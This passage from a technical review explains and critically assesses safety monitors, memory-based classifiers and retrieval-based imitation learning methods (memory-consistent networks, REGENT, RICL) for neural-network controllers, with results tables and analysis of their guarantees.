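Here δ is the target error rate, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.1, and γ is the speed of adjustment, which they set to 0.005. The term eₜ is 1 if the last margin was too small (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a success). A miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.0045, which makes the next margins larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine successes, so over a long run the margin is large enough about 90 percent of the time, whatever the conditions.

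The guarantee covers only that long-run average. With these settings, the average over T steps is at least 0.9 − 21/T. The small car in the tests drove for at most 200 steps, which gives a lower bound of 79.5 percent, and it would take 2,100 steps to reach 89 percent. If the monitor raises no alarm during a run, the same bound applies to the average probability that the vehicle was safe. But the misses may all fall at the most dangerous moments, and the measured rates did drop suddenly in difficult places such as sharp corners.

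An adaptive margin also tends to cause false alarms, because it grows when predictions are poor. To reduce these alarms, the monitor saves the stretches it predicted badly, groups similar ones and later trains an extra predictor for each group. It then uses whichever predictor best fits the current conditions.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation on two vehicles steered by neural networks. One was an F1Tenth car, a small-scale racer, driving through corridors with some of its 21 laser distance readings missing or noisy. The other was a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five. The table gives the results, in percent, for two of the hardest conditions.

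| Method | Violations predicted, 5 readings missing | Alarms correct, 5 readings missing | Violations predicted, 5 other cars | Alarms correct, 5 other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 48 | 100 | 82 | 71 |
| Robust conformal margin | 45 | 87 | 77 | 71 |
| Adaptive margin | 56 | 92 | 97 | 54 |
| Adaptive margin and extra predictors | 94 | 76 | 98 | 59 |

The full method caught nearly all violations and raised its alarms an average of more than 4.7 steps ahead, out of a possible five, but about four in ten of its alarms on the race track were false. When the laser readings were missing, most of the improvement came from the extra predictors, which have to train on data from the new conditions. A car encountering this fault for the first time would have only the adaptive margin, which caught 56 percent of violations.

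Robust conformal prediction offers a slightly stronger guarantee, because it applies to each prediction and not just to the average. It did well in the MuJoCo tests, but in the vehicle tests the shift was larger than the method allows, even in the conditions the vehicles had trained for. With five readings missing, its margins were large enough only 37 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the ordinary version and a target of 90 percent. Allowing for shift should make margins larger, so this result is odd, and Lin and colleagues do not explain it. The comparison between their monitor and the robust method is therefore hard to interpret.

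They acknowledge that training the extra predictors can take a lot of computation and suggest trying smaller models. They also assume the monitor has error-free information about the vehicle's position, the map and every obstacle. On a real road, that information would come from cameras and other sensors, often through neural networks that are themselves vulnerable to distribution shift.

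## Keeping learned systems close to their training data

The 2025 safety monitor predicts danger but does not change the controller. In another group of papers, mostly from his years at Penn, Dutta tried to make the networks more dependable by tying them to memories, which are stored training examples that represent the data near them. The distance from a new input to the nearest memory indicates how familiar the input is, and therefore how much to trust the network.

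### Recognising the familiar and the unfamiliar

In *Memory Classifiers*, Dutta, Yang and colleagues (2022) began with a toy problem, naming which of three colours a square on a black background is. A standard image network got every test picture right. They then trained it with AugMix, a method for making networks robust to corrupted images, and added random noise to the test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 33 percent, no better than guessing.

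A memory classifier first matches the input to a memory, using a similarity measure that draws on expert knowledge. A network trained only on the examples around that memory then assigns the label. If no memory is similar enough, the classifier outputs "unknown".

The main test used photographs of 1,683 acne lesions from 63 young patients. The similarity measure compared lesions by size, redness and whether glare had washed them out. On corrupted images, memory classifiers were about 9 percent more accurate on average than networks that relied on robustness training alone, but the gains were uneven. Adding memories to an AugMix network raised its accuracy on blurred images from 61 to 75 percent but lowered it from 56 to 51 percent under one kind of noise and from 68 to 65 percent on clean images.

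Dutta and colleagues also proved a bound on the error rate, but only for new cases that come from the same source as the training data. The bound therefore doesn't cover distribution shift, the problem they set out to solve. In 2023 Kuk Jin Jang, Dutta and others applied memory classifiers to electrocardiograms with physiological noise.

*Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Yang, Kaur and colleagues, uses memories to raise an alarm when camera images differ from the training data. One example is an emergency braking system whose training included only cars on the road ahead. In simulation, the car came up behind a cyclist, and the system misjudged the image and crashed. The detector compares each camera image with the nearest memories and estimates how common such images were in training. If an image is beyond a set distance from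 every memory, the estimate is zero. The detector considers several recent images together before raising an alarm, so a single odd image is less likely to trigger one.

It flagged the cyclist and marked the pixels responsible, so an engineer could see why the alarm was raised. The work won the best paper award at the 2022 International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems. Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) added conformal prediction in a follow-up, *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*.

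After an alarm, many systems stop using the network's decisions, but Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue that the system should try to recover. Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) had already tried this with images in *DC4L*, which uses reinforcement learning to choose a series of transformations that bring corrupted images closer to the training set. This improved the average accuracy of standard classifiers by up to 14.21 percent on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs.

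Memories can also limit a network's output. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent errors such as predicting that a parked car with no throttle will start to move. They used memories to divide the possible states into regions, sampled a trusted physics model to find a range of outputs for each region, and clipped the network's predictions to that range. The predictions then stay within a known distance of the physics model's output, as long as there is a limit on how sharply that output can change.

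### Copying an expert

The most developed version of this idea concerns robots that learn by imitation. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, a network learns from recordings of an expert to output the expert's action for each state. Its errors tend to compound, because a slightly wrong action takes the robot to a state the expert never visited, where the network is less reliable and its next error is likely to be larger.

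Suppose a robot makes a mistake on one step in a thousand during a 200-step task. If it recovers immediately each time, it loses an average of 0.2 steps' worth of reward. If the first mistake ruins the rest of the run, the robot loses an average of about 19 steps' worth. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples that loss.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, dealt with this by restricting what the network can output. They first select memories with an algorithm called neural gas, which spreads points through the data much as a gas fills a container. They replace each point with the closest real training state and store the expert's action there. The robot's action is then:

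action = w · a + (1 − w) · L · g, with w = e^(−λd)

Here a is the expert's action at the nearest memory and d is the distance to that memory. The network's output, g, lies between −1 and 1. L sets the largest action the network can command, and λ controls how quickly the memory's influence fades with distance. In the main experiments, L was 1 and λ was 0.1.

Take a memory at which the expert's action was 0.6:

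- At a distance of 1, w is 0.905. The memory contributes 0.543 and the network can add or subtract at most 0.095, so the action must lie between 0.45 and 0.64.
- At a distance of 20, w is 0.135. The memory contributes 0.081 and the network can add or subtract up to 0.865, so the action can be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.95.

These limits hold regardless of what the network has learned. Sherlock computes a network's output range after training, whereas this formula gives a range before training. But the range is narrow only near a memory, and it is only as safe as the expert's action at that memory.

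### What the theorem bounds

Sridhar and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the robot's expected total reward can fall below the expert's:

shortfall ≤ the smaller of H and H² · |A| · L · (1 − e^(−λD))

H is the number of steps, |A| is the number of possible actions, and D is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest memory. Adding memories never increases D and can reduce it, which tightens the bound. Ordinary networks have no comparable bound.

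The theorem assumes that the formula can reproduce the expert's behaviour everywhere, so it does not apply to experts who act very differently in two states close to the same memory. The proof also covers only tasks with a fixed list of possible actions, but the robots in the experiments choose from a continuous range.

Even where it applies, the bound is very loose, partly because it has to hold for any network, including an untrained one. A limit of H gives no information, because a robot that can earn at most one unit of reward per step can never fall further behind than that. In a 200-step task with two possible actions, at the experimental settings, the other term is smaller than H only if every possible state lies within 0.025 of a memory, a fortieth of the "near" distance in the example above.

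### Results with memory-consistent networks

The experiments, on ten simulated tasks, are better evidence that the method works. In eight of the tasks, a robot hand turned a pen, used a hammer, moved a ball or opened a door, learning each skill once from 25 demonstrations by people and once from 5,000 demonstrations by a trained program. In the other two, a car kept to its lane and a robot arm operated objects in a kitchen.

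The methods it was compared with included plain behaviour cloning, copying the nearest training example, and a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and gradually removes the noise from it. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a reference expert. The memory-consistent version used a simple network and the same settings throughout.

| Task | Demonstrations | Plain network | Nearest example | Diffusion policy | Memory-consistent network |
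|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 25 | 58.7 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 107.0 |
| Hammer | 25 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Ball | 25 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Door | 25 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Pen | 5,000 | 103.9 | 100.8 | 104.0 | 129.2 |
| Hammer | 5,000 | 107.0 | 79.2 | 109.6 | 124.7 |
| Ball | 5,000 | 103.0 | 26.0 | 103.0 | 107.8 |
| Door | 5,000 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 105.2 |
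| Lane keeping | 400 | 35.0 | 34.0 | not tested | 43.1 |

The pen result with 25 demonstrations is impressive, a 28 percent gain over the closest rival, implicit behaviour cloning, which scored 83.5. The 33 percent in the paper matches a version with settings tuned in the simulator. On the other three tasks with human demonstrations, the memory-consistent network barely improved on random behaviour. Sridhar and colleagues call the hammer result an order-of-magnitude improvement, from −11 to 262 in raw reward, but on this scale it is a rise from 2 to 4 out of 100. On the door task, implicit behaviour cloning did much better than the memory-consistent network, scoring 14.2.

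In the kitchen task, they added memories to a diffusion policy that already handled four objects almost every time. Its chance of handling a fifth rose from 2 to 8 percent, although each demonstration had included only four. They conclude that memories improve performance in every task, but in a harder driving task in their appendix, the memory-consistent network scored slightly worse than the plain one (−15.5 versus −15.0).

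Showing a plain network the memories six times as often in training raised its raw reward on the pen task from 1,845 to 2,114, while the memory-consistent network reached 3,285. The improvement therefore seems to come from the formula and not from extra practice on those examples. Performance was best when 10 to 20 percent of the training data served as memories. With more than that, the robot increasingly just copied the nearest example and did worse, even though the theorem's bound tightened.

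### REGENT: new tasks from new examples

The memories are separate from the network's parameters, so an engineer can replace them without retraining. REGENT, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses this to handle new tasks. It combines the network's action with a retrieved one using nearly the same formula, but the examples now come from demonstrations of a task the network has never seen.

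To teach the network to use such examples, Sridhar and colleagues trained it on 14.5 million steps from 145 games and simulated robot tasks. The full training set of JAT, the main competing model, has five to ten times as much data per task. They held back 12 environments for testing and left two long Atari games out of the main results because every method did poorly on them. The table covers seven of the remaining ten, at the largest number of demonstrations tested. Scores again run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. Retrieve and Play copies the expert without a network, and the last column gives JAT's best result after extra training on the new task.

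| New environment | Demonstrations | Retrieve and Play | REGENT | JAT with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: picking from a bin | 100 | 33 | 67 | 1 |
| Robot arm: inserting by hand | 100 | 69 | 82 | 61 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 10 | 82 | 86 | 4 |
| Pong | 16 | 18 | 25 | 0 |
| Alien | 6 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Hopper | 100 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

Across the five robot-arm tasks and three Atari games in the main results, REGENT averaged 60, compared with 47 for Retrieve and Play. JAT averaged at most 17, even when given retrieved examples. Much of REGENT's advantage therefore comes from copying the action taken at a similar moment, and the network adds a smaller but fairly consistent gain. Without the blending formula, REGENT did no better than a random agent in new environments.

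The network did worse than simple copying on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, robots with bodies it had not trained on. Training it on 100 Half-Cheetah demonstrations raised its score on that robot to 34. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that new bodies and very long tasks are still difficult for it.

They also trained a smaller version of REGENT, with 116 million parameters, for a collection of games called ProcGen. They compared it with MTT, a 310-million-parameter agent that also learns new games from demonstrations in its input. With four demonstrations per game, REGENT scored higher in all four games for which MTT had results. In Climber, for example, REGENT scored 6.0 and MTT scored 1.85. The MTT scores came from a paper by its developers, who had to stop each run after 200 steps, which probably lowered some of the scores.

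REGENT does come with a formal guarantee, but it has no practical value at the settings in the paper. The theorem is a close relative of the one for memory-consistent networks and again covers only tasks with a fixed list of actions:

shortfall ≤ the smaller of H and H² · (1 − e^(−λD))

Sridhar and colleagues scaled distances so that about one in twenty demonstration states has a distance at or above the maximum of 1. D is therefore 1, and with λ at 10 the expression in brackets is 0.99995. For any task longer than one step, the bound is then H, which does not rule out an agent that earns no reward.

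### RICL: retrieval on a real robot

RICL has no formal guarantees. It starts from π0-FAST-DROID, a robot model built on a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. The 400 retraining demonstrations covered 20 tasks, nearly all simple pick-and-place movements. While the robot is working, the system finds the closest moments in the user's demonstrations by comparing images from one camera. It then uses REGENT's formula to blend the model's output with the closest retrieved action.

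For comparison, Sridhar and colleagues also tried Retrieve and Play and a diffusion policy trained from scratch. Both had such low success rates on the three simpler tasks that the team did not test them on the harder ones.

When they trained the RICL model and the original further on each task's 20 demonstrations, RICL succeeded in 61.67 percent of trials and the original in 31.67 percent. They point out that the original then only matched the 31.25 percent RICL had achieved without the extra training. But 61.67 and 31.67 percent correspond to 37 and 19 successes in 60 trials, so those figures probably cover six tasks and not all eight. Comparing the two models after extra training is therefore more reliable than comparing the original's result with RICL's earlier 31.25 percent.

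RICL's retraining did not seem to damage the model's existing skills. On three familiar tasks, with irrelevant examples to retrieve, the retrained model succeeded 80 percent of the time, the same as the original. Each run took about a third longer.

Sridhar and colleagues report that the robot rarely learns anything far beyond what the original model could do and struggles with very different movements, such as a tennis forehand. Each new task seems to need at least ten demonstrations, which someone has to record by controlling the robot by hand. With only five, the robot began to repeat the original model's mistakes. It also fails when the camera position or surroundings differ greatly between the demonstrations and the test.

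Retrieval also does not keep the robot close to what it has been shown. In one task it had to move an idli plate, which has hollows for steaming rice cakes. In all 20 demonstrations, the gripper dipped into the hollows and moved the plate to the right. The robot instead moved to the left of the plate, closed its gripper and pushed. This worked, and Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the robot drew on knowledge from the original model's training. But a robot that can depart from its demonstrations in this way could also make an unexpected movement that does harm.
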